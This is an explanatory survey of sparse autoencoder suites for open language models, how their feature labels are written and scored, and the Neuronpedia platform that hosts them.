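OpenMOSS likewise tested its base-model SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Llama, and also on longer texts. With 8,192 tokens of context, far more than in training, the reconstruction error rose by 12% and L0 rose from 50 to 55. These changes are modest, but they are averages, and some latents could have stopped working altogether.

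OpenMOSS trained new dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page dates the dictionaries, called Llama Scope R1, to February 2025. They cover the residual stream and have 32,768 latents each. The file listing for OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* shows three versions, trained on 800 million tokens of general text, 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, and 400 million tokens of each. Comparing the three could show how much the choice of text determines which latents appear, but the release offers little help with this because its README is only 31 bytes long.

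### Why a good score is not enough

All of these scores measure the sum that the decoder produces, and different sets of latents can produce the same sum. In the earlier made-up example, a text activated latents for bridges, San Francisco and travel writing. Suppose the dictionary also has a latent whose direction is (3, 3, 1, 1), the sum of the first two contributions, (2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 1, −1, −1). If this latent activates in place of the bridge and San Francisco latents, the reconstruction stays the same and L0 falls from 3 to 2. The dictionary scores better, but its bridge latent is now inactive on a text about a bridge, a kind of failure that researchers call feature absorption.

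Human judgements of interpretability don't follow the scores closely either. JumpReLU SAEs balanced sparsity and accuracy slightly better than two other types, but human raters found the latents of all three about equally interpretable.

SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, includes tests of how useful a dictionary is. One checks whether a single latent is enough to recognise a known concept. Another checks whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a thing, such as which country a city is in, without altering others. Other tests cover absorption, the removal of knowledge from a model, and how well automated labels predict a latent's activity.

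These tests don't combine into one ranking. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries trained with data budgets of 5 million and 500 million. With the hundredfold increase in data, loss recovered barely changes, from 0.995 to 0.997. The score for automated labels rises from 0.648 to 0.689, but the score for avoiding absorption falls from 0.902 to 0.788, so the choice between the two dictionaries depends on their intended use. Both have at least 1,700 latents active at once, far more than the dictionaries in the public suites, so the exact numbers may not carry over. The makers of Gemma Scope wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, and repeated this in the paper on its successor.

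### Gemma Scope 2

That successor covers ten Gemma 3 models, a base and a chat version in each of the five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement of 19 December 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*, reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained over a trillion parameters.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) has two levels of coverage. Every layer of every model has SAEs at the same three sites as before, plus transcoders, in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents and with a low or high L0. Four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, have a wider choice, including residual-stream SAEs with about a million latents. The 27-billion-parameter model now has full coverage because some behaviours appear only in larger models.

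The first suite's makers chose λ and accepted whatever L0 resulted. In the second, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, so the makers can offer dictionaries by sparsity. They label dictionaries with an L0 of 10 to 20 "small", those with 30 to 60 "medium", and the rest "big" or "large". The top band starts at 90 in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's post, but at 60 in Google's model card for the 4B chat model, so a user who needs the exact L0 has to look in the configuration file. The post recommends a width of 262,000 and a medium L0 for finding features connected with some behaviour.

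McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on latents that are active too often. The first suite had a cluster of these. With a strong enough penalty, they could eliminate every latent active more than 10% of the time. Latents that are active less often tend to do slightly better in automated tests of interpretability. But if Gemma represents something on one token in five, the dictionary now has to split it among several latents or leave it out.

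**Matryoshka training.** To reduce absorption, the team used a method that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues published in 2025 and named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first m₁ of them form a small dictionary inside a larger one with m₂ latents, and so on. The loss includes a reconstruction error for each size:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₖ‖² + sparsity penalty

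where x̂₁ uses only the first m₁ latents, x̂₂ the first m₂, and x̂ₖ all of them.

In the bridge example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latents for bridges, San Francisco and travel writing but not the combined one. If the combined latent is active instead of the separate bridge and San Francisco latents, the smallest dictionary can reconstruct x only from travel writing, and its squared error rises from 0.04 to 20.04. Keeping the bridge latent active therefore gives a much lower loss. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that the smaller dictionaries tend to capture broad latents that many inputs share, and the larger ones add more specific latents.

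McDougall and colleagues found that early latents were active more often than late ones, though not in strict order. This fits the theory but doesn't establish that the latents are better units. They still list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting, which turned one San Francisco latent into eleven in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Lieberum and colleagues trained the few chat-model SAEs in the first suite on activations from ordinary documents placed inside chat markers. This time the team collected real user prompts from public datasets, had the Gemma models answer them, and trained on the resulting activations. This makes jailbreaks and refusals easier to study, because they occur in conversations. Each chat SAE starts as a copy of the base-model SAE and is then trained further, so researchers can compare the two latent by latent.

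A network can build up one feature over several layers, and separate SAEs may then list it several times or capture only part of it. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes crosscoders, whose latents each read from one layer and help to reconstruct that layer and later ones. Each of the ten models has one crosscoder, which covers the four selected layers. Cross-layer transcoders are the equivalent for MLPs, with latents that can each contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. When McDougall and colleagues traced how the 1B chat model completed a prompt, they needed fewer latents with a cross-layer transcoder than with separate transcoders for each layer to account for the same share of the influence on the answer.

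Some transcoders also have a skip connection, which adds a simple linear function of the input to the prediction:

ŷ = f₁(x)d₁ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + c + Wx

where W is a learned matrix. An MLP's behaviour is partly linear, and without W some latents would have to imitate that part. Skip connections improved reconstruction in both kinds of transcoder.

Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest sizes. Their parameter count grows with the square of the model's number of layers. To save time, the team assembled each multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones, leaving out latents that resembled one already taken from an earlier layer. They then trained the combined dictionary further.

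### Suites from 2026 and smaller releases

The largest addition of 2026 also comes from the company that made the models. In May the Qwen Team (2026) released *Qwen-Scope*, a suite of 544 SAEs for seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with one SAE for every layer in each of 14 configurations. The team used its own pretraining data, as Google had. For the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it also trained wider dictionaries to capture finer detail. The suite covers only the residual stream and has no transcoders, so it is less suited to tracing computation than Google's.

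| Suite | Models | Sites | Approximate widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Ten Gemma 3 models | The same three, plus transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries | 16,000 to 1 million |
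| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Even Google's sparse autoencoders lag behind its language models. In August 2026, its *Gemma Scope* documentation still presented the Gemma 3 suite as current. For Gemma 4 31B, an individual researcher, David Chanin, offers Matryoshka dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on his Neuronpedia page, *Gemma 4 SAEs*.

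Smaller releases matter too, partly because they were early. Joseph Bloom's 2024 dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, have 24,576 latents each. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls them the "de-facto reference release" for that model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses one of them, along with a GPT-2 dictionary from OpenAI and some for Gemma 2 2B from the makers of SAEBench. Models that already have dictionaries are the easiest to study, so an old release can keep an old model in use. The interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for much larger models, as reported in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

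EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a library for training SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) notes that the library subtracts the decoder's offset from an activation vector before encoding it. Google's published SAEs already include this step in the encoder weights. Applying it again gives the wrong feature activations, so a set of weights is of little use without a record of how to run it.

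Renewed interest in neurons raises the question of whether suites are worth training, since neurons need no dictionary. Goodfire itself published a neuron atlas in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

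Outsiders can use neither approach on the leading closed models. *Llama Scope* listed the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as proprietary in 2024, and there is still no public suite for Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's closed GPT models. Publishing the dictionaries alone would not help much, because an SAE needs activation vectors as input and only the company can produce them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) studied three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, but the trained autoencoders released with it are for open models made by others.

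## The feature page and how its label is written and tested

People usually learn about a latent from its feature page, which shows example texts, statistics and a label of a few words. A language model usually writes the label, though visitors to Neuronpedia can also contribute labels.

### The parts of a page

The most prominent part of a feature page is usually a list of the texts that activate the latent most strongly. They offer the quickest way to guess what it responds to, but they are extreme cases, and the page shows only a snippet of each. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), Chen found that the snippets on Neuronpedia's pages for one GPT-2 small dictionary are 17 tokens long and that about 91% of the activating ones peak on the middle token. Text before the snippet could cause an activation, but this seems to be rare for this dictionary. When Chen ran some of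 the snippets through the model again, each beginning with the special token that marks the start of a text, the activations had a median correlation of 0.978 with the stored ones. Without that token, the correlation was 0.082.

Good pages add examples from weaker activation ranges and a histogram of how often each strength occurs. Anthropic's pages take these examples from evenly spaced ranges of strength, so rare strong activations get as many examples as common weak ones. If 900 of a latent's 1,000 activations fall in the lowest of five ranges, four fifths of the examples on the page come from the other 100. The histogram shows that most activations are weak, but a reader who skips it will misjudge what the latent usually responds to.

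The firing frequency is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. A latent that is active on one token in five can't be about something as rare as a single bridge. The frequency depends heavily on the text, so a latent that looks dead on its page may be active on other text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. In ten million tokens of web text, cut into pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents were never active. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, as in the dictionary's training, the share fell to 5%. With short pieces of text that resembled the training data more closely, it was 1%.

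Many pages also list output words that the latent promotes or suppresses. The model has a vector u for every token it can output, and the page can score each token as

u · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The bridge latent in the earlier made-up example had the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A token with u = (2, 1, 1, 0) would score 2, and one with u = (−1, 0, −1, 0) would score −1, so the latent promotes the first token and suppresses the second. The calculation skips every layer between the latent and the output, so it is least reliable for latents in early layers.

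A latent's nearest neighbours are the latents whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with its own. Templeton and colleagues found that close neighbours consistently share a meaning or context. But latents with related meanings aren't always neighbours. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two latents in a Gemma 3 dictionary, labelled "lessons learned" and "lessons", whose cosine similarity is only 0.09. Two-dimensional maps of latents introduce further errors. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two latents about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space, but whose closeness the map distorted.

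The label matters most for finding a latent. Yan and colleagues' browser compares a search word with the labels, so a latent with a bad label may never turn up. Even a correct label may not identify one latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts had written by hand for 722 latents from two models. There were only 235 different labels, 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Most of the common labels here concern grammar, so the proportion of latents that share a label could be lower for a whole dictionary, although McCann expects automated labels to be worse. A claim that a model "uses the plural-noun feature" should therefore give the latent's number as well as its label.

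### How a language model writes and tests a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure. They showed GPT-4 some texts along with a neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short description. They then gave GPT-4 the description without the activations and had it predict the neuron's activation on every token of a set of texts. This second pass is called simulation. The score is the correlation between the real activations aₜ and the predictions pₜ:

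r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are averages over all tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. Here is a made-up case with four tokens and the label "bridges":

| Token | Real activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 2 |
| Alcatraz | 2 | 0 |
| bridge | 6 | 6 |

Both columns average 2. The products of the deviations add up to 20, and the squared deviations add up to 24 in each column, so r is 20/24, or 0.83. Predicting 6 for "bridge" and 0 for everything else would score 0.94, despite missing one of the two activations. Strong activations dominate this score, so a label can score high while missing most of the weak ones.

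Few of GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 scored well on this measure. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but that most of these well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked GPT-4's most confident labels and found that even these had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied.

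Paulo and colleagues extended the procedure to millions of SAE latents. Their program collects activations over ten million tokens and shows the language model Llama 3.1 70B 40 snippets per latent, with the activating tokens marked. Simulating so many latents would cost too much, so they replaced it with yes-or-no tests. In detection, a model reads the label and a text and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the text has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks fit the label. One can score both tests by balanced accuracy:

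½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

A model that accepts 6 of 10 activating texts and rejects 9 of 10 non-activating texts scores 0.75, while guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues estimated that fuzzing 100,000 latents with Llama would cost $676, compared with about $18,700 for simulating them one token at a time. Fuzzing scores also had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

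### Newer labels, and what a score proves

One later approach restricts the language of the labels. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, had a model write patterns from a small set of building blocks. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word and a "field" matches a category such as colours. The pattern for times of day followed by "p.m." combines a field with a symbol. These labels were about as accurate as ordinary English and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for one common method. When the researchers drew new examples for the same latent, the model wrote an identical pattern 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the two methods that used English.

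Another approach is to test a label before accepting it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing labels and tries them on prompts designed to distinguish between them. This produced better labels than writing them in one attempt.

Meng and colleagues trained a Gemma model to label a latent without examples, by inserting the latent's decoder direction into the model's own activations. With 48,000 training labels from Neuronpedia, their best version agreed with the existing label for 52% of new latents. Agreement rose to 81% for latents that came early in the Matryoshka order and had especially well-supported labels. A new label can be right even when it disagrees with the existing one. For one latent, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new one was "forever",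 which was the most active token in every example.

A label's score may reflect something other than the label's quality. Chen found that in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the marks in activating snippets nearly always include the middle token, while the marks in other snippets almost never do. A rule that classifies a snippet as activating whenever its middle token is marked, without using the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 random latents, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule that only counts marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, reached 0.969.

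The finding makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, although Chen did not show that the language models relied on this giveaway, or that removing it would change which latents score best. On fresh texts cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev reached an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about the latents, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a latent's activity.

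A high score also doesn't show that the latent captures something the model learned. McCann cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs fitted to language models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs fitted to trained models.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A label such as "brain sciences" suggests both that the latent is active only on texts about brain science and that it is active on all of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separate these two claims:

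- **Specificity** is the probability that the concept is present, given that the latent is active.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the latent is active, given that the concept is present.

If a latent is active in 100 texts and 90 of them are about brain science, its specificity is 0.9. If the collection contains 1,000 texts about brain science, its sensitivity is 0.09. Paulo and colleagues use the same terms to describe how well a label predicts activity, so their "sensitivity" is close to what Anthropic calls specificity.

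Feature pages are good for checking specificity, because they start from texts where the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It gave a 0 if the label was irrelevant to the text, a 1 or 2 if it was loosely related, and a 3 if it cleanly matched the activating words. The labels fitted the strongest activations very well, but fitted less well as activations weakened. The researchers had chosen latents with straightforward meanings, so most latents would probably score lower.

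Testing sensitivity means searching for the concept in texts where the latent may be inactive. In July 2024 Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for each of the same four concepts, from 0 (irrelevant) to 10 (highly relevant). Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge were too rare to give enough data. For the other three concepts, the latents were mostly inactive even in highly rated snippets. The latent for brain sciences did not activate on a passage about how scars in the nervous system stop nerve fibres from growing, which Claude had rated 10. The latent for tourist attractions did not activate on a description of Angkor Wat.

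Anthropic presented this work as preliminary, but it seriously weakens the usual reading of a label, because a latent may cover only a narrow part of a topic while others cover the rest. One latent that the original article hadn't highlighted was active in every snippet rated at least 9 for tourist attractions. For brain science and transit, even the most responsive latents missed some snippets, and Anthropic could not account for all the gaps by combining latents it understood.

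### Does the label fit most of the activity?

Labels written from the strongest examples may describe only a small part of what a latent does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, makes this objection about the Golden Gate latent, comparing its label to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that the label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and notes that Claude rated the median activation "irrelevant".

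Paulo and colleagues' larger tests support the general point. Labels written only from the strongest examples worked better for ruling out texts where the latent was inactive, but worse for identifying its weaker activations. Labels written from a random sample of activations scored better on average, though sampling widely can also produce labels too vague to be useful.

The choice of text can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied an early language model from Google and found that a neuron's strongest examples could suggest one simple meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another. Each list looked convincing, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. Checking a label on more examples from the same collection would not expose this problem.

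Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They add that setting very weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. A commenter on the forum post likewise suggested weighting each activation by its strength. If a latent has 90 activations of strength 1 and 10 of strength 50, a label that fits only the strong ones fits 10% of the activations but 85% (500/590) of the total activation strength.

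Weighting by strength makes sense for someone who wants to know what a latent mainly contributes to the model. The same commenter conceded that weak activations still have some effect. They matter a great deal to someone who uses the latent as an alarm. The forum post gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever its "code error" latent is active. This would cause many false alarms, but a higher threshold would miss some real errors. Steering experiments can't settle the matter, because holding the Golden Gate latent at ten times its maximum tests a strength that never occurs naturally.

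### Labels for what a latent does

Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its activating texts have no simple description. To score such labels, they generated text with and without steering and measured

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

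where p is the probability that a language model gives to the label after reading the text. If steering raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the difference is log 100, or about 4.6. Very strong steering can make any latent look clear by forcing the same output every time, so they compared latents at equal strength. Latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some apparently meaningless latents may just have the wrong kind of label.

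Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the usual method of labelling a latent, which uses the examples that activate it most strongly, with two methods that use its effect on the model's output. Combining all three worked best for predicting both what activates a latent and how it affects the output. A page with only one label therefore leaves out useful information even when the label is accurate.

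### How people use the pages

Most of these tests use a language model as the reader. Boggust and colleagues instead studied 24 AI experts at their own institution. For each of 12 GPT-2 latents, participants read a label and wrote three phrases they expected to activate the latent and a similar phrase they expected not to activate it. The score was the highest activation among the first three phrases minus the activation on the fourth. For 9 of the 12 latents, participants did at least as well with the structured patterns as with English labels.

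Extra detail in the English labels caused some of the mistakes. One latent responded to "expected to", but its label added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore thought that a sentence about the phrase's meaning would not activate the latent, but the sentence activated it strongly. Short labels failed in other cases. The pattern for days of the week led people to write single words such as "Monday", but the latent responded much more strongly to days in full sentences. The researchers had picked latents with accurate labels of both kinds, so people probably make mistakes more often with ordinary pages.

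*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies whole feature pages. Its browser, SAEfarer, is for models that sort texts into categories, such as news articles into sports and business. Each page shows examples, a histogram and how often the model correctly classifies the texts that activate the feature, and has a box where users can try their own text. Five Ph.D. students who already knew about SAEs each spent half an hour using it to explore a news classifier.

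They liked ranking latents by the model's errors, but the snippets often lacked enough context. When a latent seemed to go with mistakes, participants sometimes couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the dataset had the article in the wrong category. Copying a snippet into the test box could also give different activations, because the rest of the article was missing. Most wanted to start from a text and see every latent active on it, which a page about one latent can't show. Some doubted the quality of the SAEs because they couldn't find a meaning for certain latents or reproduce their behaviour. The pilot had five participants and no other browser for comparison, so it can't establish how well feature pages work, but it found problems that a label's score would not reveal.

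## Neuronpedia as shared infrastructure

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023. The website now hosts dictionaries from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and individual researchers in a common format, so readers can look up a latent without downloading any weights.

### From a game to a platform

Neuronpedia began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data from OpenAI and Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's database of texts that strongly activate neurons. It soon became a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

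This shows that volunteers could compete with GPT-4 at describing a neuron's strongest examples, because the score came from a simulation on those examples. According to Lin's funding page on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, the game didn't rescore explanations when somebody found a text that activated a neuron more strongly. Volunteers also couldn't keep up with the number of entries, since ten thousand explanations would cover about 0.03% of the latents in the first Gemma Scope.

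In early 2024 Lin dropped the game, which he thought served too narrow a research question, and began hosting sparse autoencoders with Joseph Bloom. They modelled Neuronpedia on the shared databases of genes, proteins and diseases that biomedical researchers use. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries supplied about 295,000 pages, and *Announcing Neuronpedia* soon reported more than 600,000.

Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, along with data covering 11 models, more than 60 million latents and over 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own dictionaries. The first collaboration with Anthropic followed in June 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 arrived the next winter. The site also hosts joint work by several organisations, such as a 2025 review of circuit research by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Goodfire's page for that review redirects to Neuronpedia.

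### From upload to page

Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, has a copy of Neuronpedia's instructions for contributors from April 2026. A contributor first publishes the dictionary's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The contributor then adds an entry to a configuration file in SAELens, a library for training and running SAEs. The entry lists the model, the L0 and the intended address of the dictionary's Neuronpedia pages.

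Next, a program called SAEDashboard runs text through the model and the dictionary and collects examples and statistics for every latent. According to PyPI's *SAEDashboard* page, it grew out of a tool that imitated Anthropic's feature pages, which explains why its pages look like Anthropic's. The example in the instructions uses 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, and takes half an hour to a few hours. With this setting, a latent active once in ten million tokens will probably have no examples on its page.

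The contributor then converts the files and emails Lin, who arranges the upload to the public database. A language model writes the labels, and the developers sometimes have to adapt its instructions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The existing instructions produced labels like "snippets of code", while new ones produced labels like "for loop and its iterable".

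Each latent has its own address, such as gpt2-small/0-res-jb/123, which gives the model, the layer and set of dictionaries, and the latent's number. Contributors name the sets, so the names aren't uniform. The dictionaries added in 2026 include both "res-matryoshka-131k" and "matryoshka-res-65k". An address identifies a latent, not a feature, so if two dictionaries each have a latent for bridges, those latents have unrelated addresses.

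### What visitors can do

Visitors can search labels by meaning, or enter a text and see which latents it activates most. On a latent's page they can test new text. They can also steer a model, save latents in lists and embed pages in their own articles. Programmers can do the same things by having their software send requests to the site through an application programming interface (API). For large amounts of data, Lin and Chanin ask people to download the bulk exports, because the API limits the number of requests per user.

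Visitors to Neuronpedia can also generate attribution graphs for supported models or upload their own. These graphs show the latents active on a prompt, with estimates of how much each one contributes to the others and to the answer. The model for an uploaded graph needs an entry on the site, which users can create (Neuronpedia, *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*). The site also displays Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders can't make new ones because that model's weights are private.

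### Checking a claim about a latent

Neuronpedia's label for a latent numbered 31936 is about third-person singular verbs, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) argues that the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. To check this, a reader needs the model and dictionary as well as the number, since every large dictionary has a latent 31936. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper about how AI agents use tools, gives all three for its latents and treats Neuronpedia's labels only as a cross-check.

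The next step is to write texts for which the two labels lead to different expectations, and to write down those expectations before running the test. These texts and film titles are made up:

| Test text | Expected if it responds to third-person verbs | Expected if it responds to "Hates" in film titles |
|---|---|---|
| She walks to work. | Active | Inactive |
| She hates the rain. | Active | Inactive |
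| We saw the film *My Landlord Loves Jazz*. | Active | Inactive |
| We saw the film *My Landlord Hates Jazz*. | Active | Active |

The last text can't show which label is better, but if the latent is inactive on it, that counts against both. If the latent is active on "She hates the rain" but not on "She walks to work", it probably responds to the word in any setting, and the new label would be too narrow. The tester should also decide in advance how strong an activation must be to count, for instance a tenth of the highest value on the page.

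In the paper's test, texts written from the old label didn't activate the latent, while two written from the new label activated it more strongly than the strongest example on Neuronpedia. These results are good evidence against the old label. They also mean the examples on a page may not include the strongest possible ones.

Another test is to put the supposed trigger where the concept is absent, such as the word "Hates" in a weather report. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies this test to latents that seem to respond to reasoning, inserting each latent's most activating tokens into text that contains no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset, so those latents respond at least partly to individual words.

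A few texts can refute a claim that a latent always responds to something, but estimating how often the latent fails to respond requires a larger sample. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences and their translations. Karne selected latents that had labels about meaning and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. If such a latent tracks the meaning, it should also be active on the Serbian translation.

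The latents failed to activate on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They failed on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on the same words in Latin letters. Karne warns that the fourfold figure is an upper bound, because the selection favoured English and Russian. The test also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that activated only earlier counted as a failure. The comparison between the two alphabets is more convincing, since the selection used neither Serbian version.

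According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site saves the results of searches and steering so that people can share them by link, but doesn't save one-off tests on a feature page. Anyone who runs such a test should record the latent's address, the exact text, the activation on each token, and whether the text began with the special starting token. That token made a large difference when Chen reran stored examples.

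### Size and additions in 2026

In October 2026 Neuronpedia's home page listed 40 models, 35 releases and more than five terabytes of data. The site's figure of over 50 million searchable latents and other vectors is either out of date or incomplete, because Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) count more than 64 million latents for Gemma Scope 2 alone in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. The home page doesn't give the number of users. As a rough sign of interest, the code had 794 stars and 98 forks (copies for separate development) on GitHub by April 2026.

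Many of Neuronpedia's newer additions are not dictionaries. The Assistant Axis, for example, from a January collaboration with Anthropic, is a single direction connected with a model's usual character as an assistant. Visitors can chat with an ordinary Llama 70B and a version with capped activations, and compare how far each drifts from that character.

In April the site added attention to circuit tracing for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Earlier graphs used transcoders, which describe only the MLPs. The new graphs, based on work by OpenMOSS, also contain units for attention, and visitors can see which latents cause attention to move information from one token to another. Lin and his co-workers also launched the Interpretability Explorer that month, a map of papers, tools and replications that anyone can add to. They started it because AI models had made research tools easy to build, but the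 results were hard to find.

The natural language autoencoders followed in May. By default, each user could request 120 explanations an hour through the API, each covering up to 16 tokens. Lin and Chanin also tried giving these autoencoders the direction of an SAE latent instead of an ordinary activation vector. This sometimes produced a sensible label, though they say they have "no idea" why.

In June, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 attention heads, the separate units within attention blocks, from 37 models. In July, Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method. When a Qwen model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spiders" as its top entry, although the model never writes the word. The title of a November Neuronpedia post mentions 1.3 million "community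 explanations" alongside the 8.6 million new neurons, so contributed explanations are again a large part of the site.

All of these tools depend on the software that runs the models, because a latent's activation is correct only if the software reads the right numbers from the right place in the model. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a program that gives 34 of these places the same names in every supported model. Lin compared its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other programs and found errors in several of those programs. Two researchers could therefore get different activations for the same latent and text just because they used different software.

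### DeepDecipher and the laboratories' own browsers

In Neuronpedia's first year, *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) presented a similar site, with a page for every MLP neuron in 25 language models. The site combined the 20 texts from Neuroscope that activated each neuron most strongly with GPT-4's explanations, which existed for only two of the models. For one model, it also had graphs of the tokens that affect each neuron. Every page had a fixed link, and programs could request the same data.

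Its search found neurons that respond to a given token. In one small model, "apple" returned eight neurons, of which five responded to the company, two responded to the fruit, and one was ambiguous. "Hello" returned seven neurons and "hola" none, which Garde and colleagues connected with the mostly English training data. That explanation is plausible, but a search with no results doesn't show that the model has no representation of "hola". The graphs start from the examples that activate each neuron most strongly, so the search could miss a word that the model represents weakly across many neurons.

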